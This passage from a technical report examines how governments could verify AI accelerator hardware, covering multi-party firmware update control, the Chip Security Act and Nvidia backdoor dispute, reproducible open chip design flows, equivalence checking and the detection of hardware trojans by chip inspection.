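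This rule alone cannot make anyone install an update. That is acceptable if the parties only want evidence, since each attestation report shows which version of the rules a device has loaded, and an owner who stays on an old version cannot prove compliance with the new one. To impose new rules, flexHEG would use *expiring licences*. An accelerator without a valid licence would stop or slow down, and each licence would state the oldest firmware version allowed. Operators could deliver licences through a one-way link that lets no data out of the data centre, which partly addresses fears of surveillance.

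Suppose five states, A to E, each hold one key. Any three can approve an update or a licence, and licences last 90 days.

**A blocked update.** A and B want a lower limit on training runs, and C, D and E refuse. The update fails because it has only two signatures, and C, D and E can keep every chip running by signing licences for the old version. But if E signs nothing, neither version has three signatures, and all five states' chips stop within 90 days.

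*International Security Applications* suggests requiring fewer signatures to extend the old version. If two were enough, C and D could prevent the shutdown. But after a real agreement, they could also cheat by secretly extending the old version for chips in their own data centres, which could not detect that a newer version existed. Keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs might prevent this, though nobody has worked out the details.

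**A colluding majority.** A, B and C could approve an update that slows down a type of chip used mainly by D. If the code is public, D can see exactly what the update will do, but D and E cannot block it. Once the old licences expire, D's chips must run the update or stop. The majority could also use an update to change the approval rule and remove D and E from the list of signers. For this reason, major powers would probably insist on a veto. A milder protection is a permanent fallback that allows a limited amount of computing whatever the others decide, but nobody could repair a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

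Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets owners evade the training limit. A, B and C sign a patch the same day, and D and E cannot block it, even if they want to exploit the flaw. An owner who received a licence yesterday can still keep using the flawed version for another 89 days. Weekly licences would cut the wait to a week at most, but every operator would need 52 licences a year, and a dispute among the signers could leave operators without a valid licence much sooner.

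A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes patches slower and the system more fragile. The last column of this table is based on an illustrative 5 per cent chance that each state loses its key, independently of the others.

| Rule | States needed to force an update | States needed to block one | Chance that lost keys end all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
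| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

None of these rules works if someone can change the software beneath it. If engineers built a guarantee processor on OpenTitan and put the signature check in the owner's firmware, the creator could still sign a new ROM_EXT that skipped the check. The states would have to share control of the creator's key as well, or make ROM_EXT impossible to update. They would also have to watch the factory load the list of signers, because if all five keys belonged to one state, that state could supply the three required signatures alone.

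### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Governments are already arguing about who controls exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would set a 180-day deadline, require exporters to report diversion or tampering, and add stronger protections in later phases. A text from the House Rules Committee (August 2025) allowed a year and called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate".

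The bill would not necessarily require changes to the chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, accepted periodic on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, or timed signals to a trusted server. None of these can switch a chip off, although the draft also let the Commerce Department approve other mechanisms.

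The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence policy act. In mid-November, it was still under consideration for that act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

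China reacted long before any of this could become law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits on China. The regulator cited calls in Congress to track chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

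Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that users couldn't control and that would invite attacks. He distinguished such a switch from optional software that the user controls, like remote wipe on a phone.

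Nvidia's position on location checks is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

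Nvidia has built much of what the bill asks for. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across data centres. Nvidia presented it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' servers. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies specialising in AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department.

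### What openness could have settled

If Nvidia had published its firmware source code, Chinese experts could have looked for the functions their regulator suspected. The most useful code would have been that of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. If the experts could also have compiled the code themselves and matched its hash to an attestation report, they would have had good evidence that Nvidia's released firmware contained no tracking or shutdown command. This evidence would have been much stronger than Reber's statement, which readers have to take on trust.

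Open code could also let reviewers test the claims of the bill's supporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that timed location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The client software that answers a location request can be short, and reviewers could confirm that it signs a random number and sends nothing else.

A hidden circuit would be harder to rule out, because the chip that might contain it also produces the attestation report. Publishing the H20's RTL would have narrowed the search, but China would still have needed evidence that the factory had made the published design. Publication would also have revealed Nvidia's most valuable asset, so companies are unlikely to take this step for any leading accelerator.

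Openness would also not have shown what Nvidia might do later. Nvidia controls the keys that sign the firmware and is subject to American law. Even if the 2025 version has no shutdown command, the 2027 version could have one. Fleet Intelligence went from an optional service to a condition for some customers within a year, and that change required only a decision by the company. A Chinese buyer could refuse new firmware, as long as the old version did not expire, but would then miss security fixes.

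Shared control of updates would address this worry more directly than published code. If China held one of the signatures required for an update, Nvidia could not add a shutdown command without China's consent. But the United States would be unlikely to let China, which it suspects of benefiting from smuggling, veto the location checks. The United States wants a report that the buyer cannot suppress, while China objects to any chip that reports to the United States. Perfectly open hardware would have let both governments agree on what the H20 did, but it would not have resolved this disagreement.

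## Can outsiders rebuild and check a chip's layout?

Two governments that agree on a chip's source code (RTL) could still disagree about the chip, because the foundry works from a layout that software generates from the code in several steps. An open design flow gives outsiders two ways to check those steps. They can run the same software on the same RTL and see whether it produces the same layout. Or they can recover the circuit from the shapes in the official layout and prove that it does what the RTL describes.

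Programmers have for years checked software by rebuilding it. If several people compile the same source code and all get a file bit-for-bit identical to the official one, then anyone who tampered with the official build must have tampered with all of theirs too. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this for the layout of a manufactured chip. Most of the tools exist, and the obstacles are fairly mundane.

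### Getting the same file twice

Yosys, the open synthesis program, uses a program called ABC for much of its work. ABC improves a circuit through many small changes but does not converge on one best circuit, so a trivial difference in its input can lead to a different netlist. A beginner reported in *Gate Count Instability from Functionally Equivalent RTL*, a thread on the Yosys forum, that rewriting parts of a tiny processor in equivalent forms changed its size by 100 to 200 gates. According to the reply, even a difference in comments, blank lines or operating system can change the netlist.

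To get an identical file, an outsider therefore needs the exact RTL, including blank lines, and the same scripts, timing constraints and random seeds. They also need the same versions of the tools, the libraries those tools load, the PDK, its standard gates and any ready-made memory blocks. Designers who use open tools can publish all of this if they keep good records. LibreLane, an open program that runs a whole flow from RTL to layout, saves every intermediate file so that others can repeat a run step by step, according to VLSIDA's *LibreLane*. *OpenLane 2* mentions the Bazel-ORFS project, which runs OpenROAD's scripts in a build system that isolates each step from anything the designer has not declared.

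Even with complete build instructions, outsiders can't reliably check a layout by rebuilding it if the same input can give different outputs. In *Non-determinism with OpenROAD*, developers describe two Yosys runs on the same machine that produced different results from the same input. They apparently traced the problem to a list of modules sorted by memory address, which varies from run to run. YosysHQ's *Extract ABC results in the order of assigned_cells* fixed a separate bug that made results depend on which of several parallel ABC runs finished first. Both are ordinary bugs with simple fixes, but either could have made an honest rebuild look like evidence of tampering.

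Closed tools can have the same problem. In *Timing/Fitter results depend on build system*, a user of Quartus, a proprietary program for FPGAs, reports that the same project and seed gave different results on an AMD workstation and an Intel server, contrary to the documentation. This is a single complaint, and the cause may have been something other than Quartus, but the user had no source code to check.

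The nearest thing to a demonstration is the TKey, an open USB security key made by Tillitis. Tillitis' *release notes* list the software container and input files to use, and the hash that a clean build should produce. The key's repository, *Board designs, FPGA verilog, firmware for TKey*, fixes the versions of Yosys and of nextpnr, the place-and-route program, and patches nextpnr's handling of random seeds. But the resulting file configures an FPGA, whose circuits already exist. A chip layout is a much larger drawing that also depends on a foundry's PDK.

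An ordinary file hash is a poor test of whether two layouts match. A GDSII file can list its parts in any order, and just opening and resaving it can change the hash, according to Tech Design Forums' *Layout-database file control*. Timestamps also cause trouble, and a build script from the open SkyWater PDK (2021) resets all of them in its layout files to zero for consistency.

Comparing the shapes themselves is better than comparing hashes. Software overlays the two drawings and keeps only the areas that only one of them covers. If nothing remains on any layer, the layouts are the same, even if their hashes differ. LibreLane already makes this comparison within a single run. According to ocdcpro's *GDS Export*, two programs, Magic and KLayout, write the final layout independently, and LibreLane checks that their shapes match. An outsider could use the same method to compare a rebuilt layout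 with the official one.

### Basilisk

Basilisk, the Linux-capable chip from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, would be the most interesting chip to rebuild. It measures 34 square millimetres and has a 64-bit RISC-V processor, a memory controller, video output and USB. IHP, a German research institute with its own production line, manufactured it in a 130-nanometre process with an open PDK. All the code it runs from power-on until Linux has started is also open. The November 2026 thesis *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* still calls it the largest chip made with an end-to-end open flow.

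The designers had to improve the tools a good deal to get there. They started from an open flow written for Iguana, an earlier version of the design manufactured with commercial tools. *Insights from Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2024) reports the gain from each change to synthesis. It measures area in *gate equivalents*, each the size of a minimal two-input NAND gate.

| | Baseline open flow | Better selection circuits | Better logic optimisation | Better arithmetic |
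|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area, million gate equivalents | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Estimated clock speed | 33 MHz | 37 MHz | 71 MHz | 77 MHz |
| Gates on the longest path | 182 | 149 | 54 | 51 |
| Synthesis time | 5.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Peak memory | 217 GB | 105 GB | 76 GB | 75 GB |

Each column includes the changes to its left. The first change stopped Yosys from building wasteful circuits for selecting one item from a list, which had included logic for selections that could never occur. The second gave ABC a library of near-optimal circuits for small functions of up to six inputs. It also supplied the real delay of each gate, where ABC had treated all gates as equally slow. Finally, the team built the slowest calculation, a multiplication followed by two additions, from hand-optimised parts. Together, the changes made the chip 2.3 times faster and shrank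 its logic by a factor of 1.6.

The 77 MHz figure is a post-synthesis estimate that the team calculated with a commercial program. A second paper, *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025), reports that the manufactured chip ran at 62 MHz at its normal 1.2 volts and at up to 102 MHz at 1.64 volts. Commercial synthesis still gave clearly better results. The open flow's best results for area and longest path were both within 50 per cent of the commercial ones.

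An outsider could rerun the flow over a weekend. On a 2.5 GHz server processor, synthesis took about two hours and placement and routing took about 24. Scheffler and colleagues say that third parties can reproduce the layout, but they do not report that anyone has. Users have found problems in Yosys, so the files might not match.

Basilisk also shows why a check should start from the original source code. Its RTL is written in SystemVerilog, which Yosys could not fully read at the time, so four programs first gathered the files and translated them into plain Verilog. An outsider who compared the netlist only with the translated version would miss any error or tampering in the translation. The team later replaced these programs with Yosys-Slang, which lets Yosys read SystemVerilog directly. This leaves fewer steps to check, although Yosys-Slang could also contain errors.

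### The HEP security chip

When Scheffler and colleagues surveyed the OpenTitan designs in 2024, none was open from end to end, although some test chips had used partly open tools. The German HEP project, which began in March 2021 with government funding, brought together universities, research institutes and companies to try to make a security chip that was open from end to end. It produced a hardware security module, a chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations, intended mainly for cars.

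Henkes, Reith and colleagues report in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* that IHP manufactured working chips about a year and a half into the project. The design combined a small RISC-V processor with 256 kilobytes of memory and a circuit for AES encryption. It targeted only 25 MHz, partly because a bug in the open design flow forced the team to switch off the step that chooses gate sizes.

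The flow was less open than the project had hoped. No European foundry offered an open PDK when the work began, so the team used IHP's proprietary one and helped start work on the open PDK that Basilisk later used. Commercial tools inserted the *scan chain*, which links a chip's registers together so that a tester can read and set them. Proprietary tools also checked that the layout obeyed the foundry's geometric rules and matched the netlist, and they found no errors in what the open tools had produced. IHP then used its own software to add metal to the layout's empty areas, a routine step that helps with manufacturing. An outsider with the designers' file would therefore not have had the exact layout that went onto the masks.

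The team found no suitable open design for a trustworthy random number generator or for *non-volatile memory*, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A finished security chip would need both, and without non-volatile memory it cannot store its own keys and firmware between uses. Ordinary memory, which was not part of the logic that the open tools synthesised, took up nearly nine-tenths of the first chip (10.2 of 11.5 square millimetres). The project still lacked an open European program for generating such memory blocks.

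The project did produce useful methods for checking designs. Formal verification of the processor found several bugs that occur in rare cases, some of them already known. The team also wrote a tool that adds protection against side-channel attacks to encryption circuits, and put the protected circuit into the second and third chips. When Henkes and colleagues wrote, the team had tested that protection only on an FPGA and planned to repeat the tests on the finished chips.

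A later configuration, HEP-Alliance's *hsm*, adapts the module to IHP's open PDK. It came with a warning about routing problems on the chip's east side, but a copy published as OpenMicrochips' *IHP130-hsm* describes the design as otherwise ready to send to the factory. It is unclear whether anyone has manufactured this version.

### Proving that a netlist matches the RTL

If the designers publish the official layout along with the netlist, outsiders can use equivalence checking to find out whether the circuit is right. They don't need to reproduce the layout, so the check works even if their own tools would have built a different one.

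The counter that stops at ten is small enough to check by hand. Call the four binary digits of its count *b3*, *b2*, *b1* and *b0*, from left to right. The RTL requires the counter to stop when the count is ten or more. An honest netlist does this with two gates:

*stop = b3 AND (b2 OR b1)*

Suppose a doctored synthesis tool has disconnected *b1*, leaving *stop = b3 AND b2*. The checker feeds the same count into the RTL's rule and the netlist's gates and compares the answers. The answers can differ only for counts of eight or more, since *b3* is 0 for all the others.

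| Count | Binary | RTL stops? | Honest netlist stops? | Doctored netlist stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1000 | No | No | No |
| 9 | 1001 | No | No | No |
| 10 | 1010 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| 11 | 1011 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| 12 to 15 | 11xx | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real checkers use a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, instead of writing out the table. They join the two circuits with a gate that outputs 1 whenever the answers differ, then use the solver to look for an input that produces a 1. The solver would return ten or eleven as a counterexample for the doctored netlist, but for the honest one it would report that no such input exists, which proves that the two circuits agree for every possible count.

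The checker does the same for the next value of each of the four digits. If both circuits start at zero and always compute the same next count from the same current count, their counts can never differ, which no amount of testing could establish for a large chip.

On a real chip, the checker pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. This splits the problem into many smaller ones, but some are still hard. The multiplier on Basilisk's slowest path takes two 53-bit numbers, and testing every possible pair at a billion pairs a second would take more than two quadrillion years. A solver can usually avoid most of that work by finding points inside the two circuits that always carry the same value, but a hand-optimised multiplier may have few such points in common with a simple one. Engineers then have to divide the proof themselves, as the HEP team did for its AES circuit.

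No known method can quickly prove whether any two circuits are equivalent. The general problem is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for solving it would prove that P equals NP. In practice, checkers only need to compare the RTL with circuits that software has derived from it, and these usually resemble the RTL closely enough for the proof to finish.

A strict check can also reject a netlist that works. For example, if a counter starts at zero and never goes past ten, ten is the only count it reaches with both *b3* and *b1* equal to 1. A synthesis tool could therefore use a single gate, *stop = b3 AND b1*. The check would fail because the circuits disagree at twelve, a count that never occurs in normal use. The difference could matter if an attacker can alter the count. If a laser pulse pushed it to twelve, the original counter would stay there, but the simplified one would continue to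 fourteen.

### From the netlist to the shapes

Placement and routing software changes the netlist again, for example by substituting stronger gates, so the outsider has to repeat the equivalence check on the final version. Donaldson and Wickerson use this kind of check to look for bugs in placement and routing programs. They point out that it finds incorrect changes to the netlist but not mistakes in the placement and routing themselves, such as sending two signals through the same switch.

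Another comparison, called *layout versus schematic*, covers that gap. In the open flow that Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4* describes, Magic recovers the circuit from the shapes in the layout, and another program, Netgen, compares it with the netlist. Together, these checks test whether the layout matches the RTL without relying on the software that produced the layout. They still rely on the PDK, which defines how each kind of gate behaves and which shapes form a transistor. Someone who could alter the outsider's copy of the PDK could make a wrong circuit pass the checks.

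The table compares rebuilding with the other checks, assuming that the checking software is honest.

| Problem | Would a rebuild with the same tools find it? | Would equivalence checking find it? | Would layout versus schematic find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewires the finished layout | Yes | No | Yes |
| The designers' copy of Yosys is doctored and changes the logic; the outsider's copy is clean | Yes | Yes | No |
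| A flaw in Yosys's public source code changes the logic | No | Yes | No |
| The designer types `count <= 10` and the counter stops at eleven | No | No | No |
| Synthesis weakens the protection against side channels but keeps the logic the same | No | No | No |

### What the proof does not cover

Side channels are the least obvious gap. The HEP chip protects its keys through *masking*, which splits each secret bit into random parts so that the chip's power use does not depend on the secret. Suppose the secret bit *k* is *a XOR b*, and a circuit needs to combine it with another bit, *x*. The circuit can handle the two parts separately:

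*(x AND a) XOR (x AND b)*

A synthesis tool may notice that a smaller circuit gives the same answer:

*x AND (a XOR b)*

An equivalence checker will accept the change because the two formulas agree for every input. But the smaller circuit computes *a XOR b* as an intermediate step, which puts the secret bit on a wire, where an attacker measuring the chip's power use may be able to detect it. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Designers have to tell the synthesis tool to leave masked circuits unchanged, and reviewers have to confirm that it did.

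Duplicate circuits have a similar problem. The second copy of OpenTitan's processor adds nothing to the chip's function unless a fault occurs, so an overly aggressive tool could remove such a duplicate without affecting the proof.

The scan chain is another exception, since software often adds it after synthesis and it does not appear in the RTL. Engineers typically run the equivalence check with the chain switched off, because the circuit behaves differently in test mode. Anyone who can switch the chain on in a finished chip may be able to read out keys. Henkes and colleagues showed that an attacker with optical equipment could extract data from the chain's registers even when test access was disabled. A reviewer has to check separately who can use the chain and how the chip locks it.

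Equivalence checking also assumes that a circuit's signals always have time to settle. A netlist can compute the right function too slowly, so that a register stores the output before it has settled. Engineers check for this with timing analysis, which depends on the PDK's figures for each gate's speed. For analogue circuits, equivalence checking covers only the connections. In OpenTitan, it could show that the random number generator is connected to the right logic, but it could not verify the closed generator itself.

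### When the design tools are compromised

The main reason to check synthesis software's output is that the software might alter the chip. Hashmat and colleagues at Purdue University modelled 717 attack paths. The largest group, 216 paths, would plant a hardware trojan or backdoor, but none of these is among the 60 paths rated highly feasible. Of those 60, 32 would disrupt the tools or abuse access to them, and 28 would tamper with the design in other ways.

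The researchers carried out three attacks, all on Yosys. The first secretly copied the design, the second stopped Yosys from producing a usable netlist, and the third inserted an invalid component. The third made later stages of the flow fail, so the designers would have noticed it. The experiments show that compromised library code can read and change a design during synthesis, but not that an attacker can use it to insert a working trojan that passes the usual checks. A capable state would presumably put more effort into an attack than the three researchers, who used a desktop computer.

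Hashmat and colleagues consider rebuilding only a partial defence. It helps against tampering with the tools on one company's computers, but it does not detect malicious instructions in the scripts that run the design flow, because everyone who rebuilds the chip uses the same scripts.

Computer scientists have worried for decades about tools that secretly tamper with what they produce. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added to the new compiler both the code that inserted the password and the code that did this copying. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and people who read it would find nothing wrong, even though recompiling it with the corrupt compiler would produce another corrupt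 compiler.

David A. Wheeler's remedy, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second, unrelated compiler. He described it fully in a 2009 dissertation and demonstrated it on GCC, a widely used compiler.

1. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new copy of the suspect compiler. Its bits differ from those of the official copy, but it should behave in the same way.
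2. The investigator uses the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. The investigator compares the result with the official compiler, which its makers also produced by having the compiler compile itself. If the official compiler is honest and always gives the same output for the same input, the two files are identical.

The unrelated compiler only has to be free of a trick that would corrupt this particular source code in the same way, so it can be untrustworthy in other respects.

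Part of this carries over to chip design. Yosys is an ordinary program, so an investigator could build it with two unrelated compilers, preferably on processors from different manufacturers, and give both copies the same RTL. The two copies should produce identical netlists because they were built from the same source code. If they don't, somebody may have tampered with a compiler or a computer. Bugs like the one with memory addresses are therefore a security problem, because they would cause false alarms and let a real attacker blame a mismatch on a bug.

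The method works less well between two different synthesis programs. Yosys and a commercial tool will build different circuits from the same RTL even if neither has been tampered with, so an investigator cannot compare their netlists bit by bit. Running both is practical enough. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), where HEP means high-energy physics and not the German project, puts identical designs through open and commercial flows to compare their size, speed and power use. But an investigator would still need an equivalence checker to show that the two netlists agree, and could instead use it to compare one netlist directly with the RTL.

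Chip design tools are easier to trust than compilers in one respect. Yosys is not used to build itself, so a corrupt copy cannot insert malicious code directly into the next version, as Thompson's compiler did. It would have to corrupt a processor that someone later used to build the next version of Yosys, which is conceivable but far more difficult.

A malicious change in the public source code is a more realistic worry, because every honest build would include it. The equivalence check is the better defence against this, as long as the change affects the logic.

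### Open tools, commercial tools and independent checkers

Outsiders can read, fix and rebuild open tools. For example, automated Debian Linux tests build the layout viewer KLayout repeatedly under varying conditions and get identical files, according to Reproducible Builds' *klayout*. Users can also share their scripts freely, which *The OpenROAD Project* lists as one reason its software makes research reproducible. But attackers can try to join Yosys's more than 550 contributors or compromise one of the outside libraries it uses.

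Commercial vendors can restrict who changes their code. They also have paying customers who find bugs, and contracts that give them a reason to fix those bugs. But customers mostly have to trust the vendor's internal controls. Commercial products also contain open-source code. Hashmat and colleagues quote an industry finding that more than 90 per cent of codebases in computer hardware and semiconductors do, and note that Cadence warns in its annual report of vulnerabilities from such code. They measured only open tools in detail, so their measurements are not evidence that commercial tools are safer.

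Honest mistakes occur in both open and commercial synthesis programs. In 2020, Yann Herklotz and John Wickerson tested four synthesis programs for FPGAs with randomly generated Verilog. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* reports wrong netlists from Yosys and two commercial programs, Vivado and XST, but not from Quartus. Yosys has had such bugs since. In *synth command produces a non-equivalent circuit for a complex, fuzzed Verilog design*, the user Q-Elvis reports a netlist that failed an equivalence check.

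A good independent checker makes it much less important who wrote the synthesis software. A company can already buy synthesis from one vendor and equivalence checking from another, so that a mistake has to get past both. Rival governments could each write their own checker, which is much less work than writing a competitive synthesis tool.

They could also reduce their reliance on the checker. When a SAT solver finds that two circuits never differ, it can output a proof made of many simple steps. A much smaller program can then check each step, and researchers have formally proved some of these small programs correct. Outsiders then don't need to trust the solver, because the small program would reject an invalid proof. They would still need to trust the software that turns the RTL and the netlist into a formula, because if the formula is wrong, a valid proof doesn't show that the two match.

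*Verified synthesis* uses a synthesis tool that has been proven correct. Andreas Lööw's Lutsig, published in 2021, translates Verilog into a netlist and comes with a computer-checked proof that the netlist behaves as the Verilog requires, so that step needs no separate equivalence check. Lutsig accepts only part of the Verilog language and targets FPGAs, so it could not have produced Basilisk. It might suit a small, critical part of a guarantee processor, such as the logic that counts operations or checks signatures, where a somewhat slower circuit would be acceptable. Its proof covers only the circuit's function, so it would not protect against side channels.

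Independent checking can also help projects that depend on commercial synthesis, such as OpenTitan. If OpenTitan's partners released the final netlist and layout, outsiders could test them against the public RTL without owning the software that produced them. The foundry would probably be the main obstacle, because a layout made with its confidential PDK reveals the shapes of its standard gates. The partners could instead show the files to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy a cautious customer, but a rival government would want its own experts among the reviewers.

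## Does the manufactured chip match its published layout?

Even if outsiders have proved that the counter in the published layout stops at ten, the foundry could make a chip whose counter stops at twelve. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* uses the term *proof of fabrication* for evidence that the chip matches the layout. This evidence has to come from the chip itself.

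### What a dishonest foundry could change

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon of each transistor. The choice of element determines whether a high or a low voltage switches the transistor on. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that a foundry could sabotage a gate by changing only its dopants. The gate's output then sticks at 0 or 1, but its wires and outlines still match the layout.

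Their main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They worked from published descriptions of the design and altered no real chips. The generator encrypts a changing 128-bit number with a changing 128-bit key. The trojan fixes the key and all but 32 bits of the number, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only about four billion possibilities to try. The output still passes standard statistical tests, as would the output of a rigged random source hidden in OpenTitan's closed circuits. The altered generator can also pass its built-in self-test, which compares a 32-bit checksum, because the attacker can search for fixed bits that produce the expected checksum.

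A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants after all. But in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues expect that getting good enough images of this kind across a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

The A2 trojan, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues described in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), adds only a circuit about the size of one gate to the layout. Its capacitor gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and the charge normally leaks away. If a malicious program makes the wire switch many times in quick succession, the capacitor fills and the circuit flips a bit that gives the program full control of the processor. The researchers had a chip made with this trojan in an open-source processor, and the attack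 worked. A2 doesn't need the dozens of gates that a conventional trojan uses to recognise a particular 64-bit trigger value. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to trigger it.

An inspection that only compares shapes can therefore miss a dopant change, and tests that only run the chip can miss A2. Someone could find A2 with a microscope, but only by checking every gate-sized patch of the chip.

Designers have proposed defences against A2. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions an on-chip monitor that looks for suspicious switching, and *T-TER* (2019) proposes laying out wires so that tampering near sensitive ones leaves evidence. But the suspect foundry would also make the monitor and the wires, so somebody would still have to inspect them.

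### Ways to inspect a chip

Inspection methods vary widely in speed and detail. The table's figures for electron microscopy come from a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, and most of those for infrared imaging come from the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang.

| Method | Finest detail | Speed | What it requires | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Contacts inside single gates, at least down to the 28 nm generation | About 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre | A specialist laboratory and skilled staff | No |
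| X-ray ptychography | About 15 nanometres in a 2017 demonstration | Hours for a tiny block | A particle accelerator | Yes, in principle |
| Infrared imaging (IRIS) | About one micrometre | Seconds per square millimetre | A modified digital camera and a microscope | Yes, even on its circuit board |
| Scan-chain tests | The logic between registers | Fast enough for routine factory testing | Access to the chain and the right test patterns | Yes |
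| Side-channel tests | Small differences in power use, delay, heat or radiation | Depends on the measurement | Usually a reference chip known to be clean | Yes |

X-ray ptychography reconstructs a chip in three dimensions from the way it scatters X-rays. It would be close to ideal if it were faster. In 2024, *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, gave the speed as about three hours for "20 cubic microns". Even if that means a cube 20 micrometres on each side, imaging one square millimetre would take about ten months. Newer equipment may be faster, but only a handful of physics laboratories could do the work.

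Side-channel tests are much cheaper. Extra circuitry draws power and slows signals slightly, so an altered chip should give different measurements from a clean one. But no two clean chips are exactly alike, and Hu and colleagues note that these differences can hide a small trojan. The tests also need a clean chip for comparison. Inspectors could measure several chips, take them apart under a microscope to confirm that they were clean, and then use the earlier measurements as a reference for the rest of the batch.

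### Four generations under the microscope

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well the microscope works on real chips with about a million gates. The chips came from four process generations, from 90 nm down to 28 nm. These names roughly indicate how small the chips' features are.

A red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, of which four represented added logic and six represented replaced logic. It altered the layout files instead of the chips, according to All About Circuits, which makes no difference when comparing the two. The blue team had to compare the chips with the layouts and find a total of 40 altered cells among 3.4 million. A *cell* is a ready-made block, usually a single gate, that designers take from a library.

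The blue team milled each chip open and chemically etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible. They photographed this layer with the microscope in overlapping tiles. Software joined the tiles, matched them to the layout and cut out a picture of every cell. To find added logic, it looked for *vias*, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, in places where the layout had only filler. To find replaced logic, it compared each cell with another cell that had the same label in the layout.

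In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better method for finding replaced cells. The table shows both sets of results.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time, 2023 (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
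| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. The three missed changes were all on the most advanced chip. They matter much more than the false alarms, because a person can check a few hundred suspicious images in a day or two. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *detecting manipulations in microchips* that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning might catch such changes. A better comparison method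 later found all three in the existing images. That method did badly on the 65 nm chip, where it misclassified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

The imaged areas were small. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the pace used for the 28 nm chip would need about three and a half years to image it. The H100's features are also much finer. A separate guarantee processor would be far easier to image.

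### Gates that look the same

The red team in 2023 chose its replacements at random, but a competent attacker would choose ones that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues therefore examined the libraries to see which cells an inspector could confuse.

They averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell type to remove noise and recorded the positions of its vias. Then they compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored their similarity as the share of vias in the two cells that coincide. For example, if 12 of the 16 vias in two cells coincide, the score is 0.75.

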